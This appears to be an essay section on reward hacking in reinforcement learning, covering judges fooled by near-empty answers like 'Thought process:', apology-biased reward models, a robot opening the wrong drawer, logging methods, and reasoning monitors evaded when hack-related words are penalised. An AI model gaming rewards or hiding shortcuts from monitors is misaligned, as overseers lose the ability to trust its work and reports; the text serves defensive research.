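The clearest recorded case of training finding an unusual output comes from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model as the judge. The judge received the question, a correct reference answer and the policy's answer. The policy's reward was 1 if the judge marked the two answers as matching and 0 otherwise. In one run, the policy stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept accepting.

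Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such responses, such as a single space or a colon, on several judges. The table gives the percentage that each judge wrongly accepted on a set of general questions.

| Judge | Average of ten responses | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 28.9 |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Claude 4 | 0.7 | 4.1 |

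The Qwen judge accepted "Thought process:" 67% of the time. A policy that answered fewer than two thirds of these questions correctly would therefore score higher by writing those two words every time. Asking judges to reason first or taking a majority vote did not reliably help. Adding 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong, to a judge's original 160,000 training examples reduced the error almost to zero, even for openings not among the new examples.

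No score in this case was extreme, since a false "yes" earned the same 1 as a correct answer. An ordinary model often begins with "Solution" but seldom stops there, so these outputs were probably rare at first, and training only had to teach the model to stop early. A weak KL penalty would not have prevented this. If honest answers earn 0.4 on average and the opening alone earns 0.67, then at β = 0.01 the opening could take over from a base probability as low as about 2 in a trillion.

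### Apologies and wrong drawers

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept apologising until the training run collapsed. The paper doesn't report how often apologies appeared before training, but chatbots apologise often enough that this was probably a common bias.

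Their remedy, R2M, updates part of the reward model at every training step, using the policy's internal activations. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, rose from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%. However, R2M creates its training pairs by labeling the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as better and the lowest-scoring as worse. If the highest-scoring answer is an exploit, the update would train the reward model to favor it even more.

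*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes robot experiments in which an error was already common before training. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer, and a reward model called Robometer scored its attempts from camera images. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training against Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of success raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the noise. On a physical robot, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% for the original policy.

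A developer would not have found the problem by checking only the success rate or Robometer's overall accuracy. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. The overall figure was high because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues explain the increase with the formula for the optimal KL-penalised policy. For large β, the share of an outcome k changes by approximately

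p_k · (m_k − m) / β

where p_k is its share of the initial rollouts, m_k its average score and m the average score of all rollouts. Opening the wrong drawer scored well above the average attempt, so it became more common even though successes scored at least as highly. When one outcome can replace only certain others, the comparison should be with those others. In a block-stacking task, this rule singled out one of three arrangements of the blocks before training. In that arrangement, training raised the share of wrong blocks stacked from 20% to 69%, and it did not raise it in the other two.

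The check requires only rollouts from the initial policy, and its predictions held in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues tried it. But it needs enough examples of an outcome to estimate that outcome's average score. A one-in-a-million outcome will usually be missing from the sample, so the check finds common biases but usually misses tail exploits.

The table compares these cases with two that appeared earlier.

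| Case | Frequency before training | Score | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | ordinary | common bias |
| Apologies | unknown, probably common | high | probably a common bias |
| Near-empty answers | probably rare | same as a correct answer | rare output without an extreme score |
| Repeated "the" | rare in extreme form | over a billion | tail exploit that researchers planted |
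| Gibberish | too rare to sample | 26 points above GPT-5's answers | tail exploit found by a special search |

The tail exploits in the table came from a planted error and a deliberate search. The failures that arose in training against an existing reward model or judge did not need extreme scores. This fits the view that errors related to the kind of output currently cause more trouble than heavy tails, although developers are more likely to notice and report failures that become common.

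### What to log during training

The average reward is a poor warning sign, because it rises whether training is finding better answers or exploits. These measurements are more useful:

- The highest scores in each batch, with the full outputs, and the share of the total reward that comes from the top 0.1%. A second reward model or a person should check some of these outputs.
- Answer length and KL divergence together. In the run that collapsed into near-empty answers, length fell below 30 tokens as the divergence surged.
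- The frequency of phrases and formats compared with the base policy. An exploit that has grown from one in a million to 1% of outputs adds only about 0.08 nats to the average KL divergence, but it has become 10,000 times as common.
- The frequency of each kind of failure, as well as the success rate. The success rate alone would have missed the wrong drawers.

The policy's internal activations may also help detect exploits. Huang and colleagues sorted answers by hand into exploits and normal answers, then measured how similar their activations were. The average similarity was 0.67 between two exploits and 0.75 between two normal answers, but only 0.45 between an exploit and a normal answer. A developer who has found a few examples of an exploit could look for more by searching for answers with similar activations. This may not reveal a new kind of exploit, since a legitimate answer in an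 unusual style might also have activations unlike those of normal answers.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can reveal a shortcut that isn't visible in the answer. It stops being reliable if training penalises what the model writes there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes this happening in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words about hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

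If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, of which the model mentioned 80, down from 89, and didn't mention 46, up from 11. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while hacking increased. In a comparable run where the training signal no longer had access to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in such talk.

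### When rare high scores deserve more weight

Suspicion of every rare high score has a cost, because some of those scores belong to the best solutions. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately amplify them. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward equals the probability of exceeding a threshold τ, averaged over all thresholds. Their method, TailRL, maximises the average logarithm of that probability instead:

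∫₀¹ ln P(U > τ) dτ

The slope of ln p is 1/p, so the rarer it is to exceed a threshold, the more weight that threshold gets. With N rollouts per prompt, the weight relative to ordinary training is

(1 − (1 − p)^N) / p

At N = 16, a reward level that the policy reaches half the time gets a weight of 2, and one that it reaches once in 100,000 attempts gets a weight of almost 16. The policy still has to sample the rare output, but each appearance has a larger effect.

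In a maze task, TailRL learned from starting policies that found a shortest path only 0.01% of the time, while GRPO and RLOO failed to learn reliably. In another task, a model had to rewrite slow programs to run faster. At the start, 2.1% of its attempts were both correct and faster. GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the original program, which reliably earned a reward of about 1. With TailRL, the best of 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast as the original on average, compared with 0.98 times for GRPO and 0.96 for RLOO. A single attempt was less likely to be correct with TailRL, because the policy kept trying riskier changes.

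In all four of their tasks, Ramasubramanian and colleagues could calculate the reward from a known answer or by running a program. To prevent false high scores, they gave no reward to a program that failed any test, and they measured speed on a simulated processor so that random variation in timing could not look like an improvement. A learned reward model lacks these protections. If it overrated one output in 100,000, TailRL would give that score almost 16 times its usual weight, as it would for a brilliant solution. A developer who wants these gains therefore needs an independent way to check the rare high scorers before training amplifies them.
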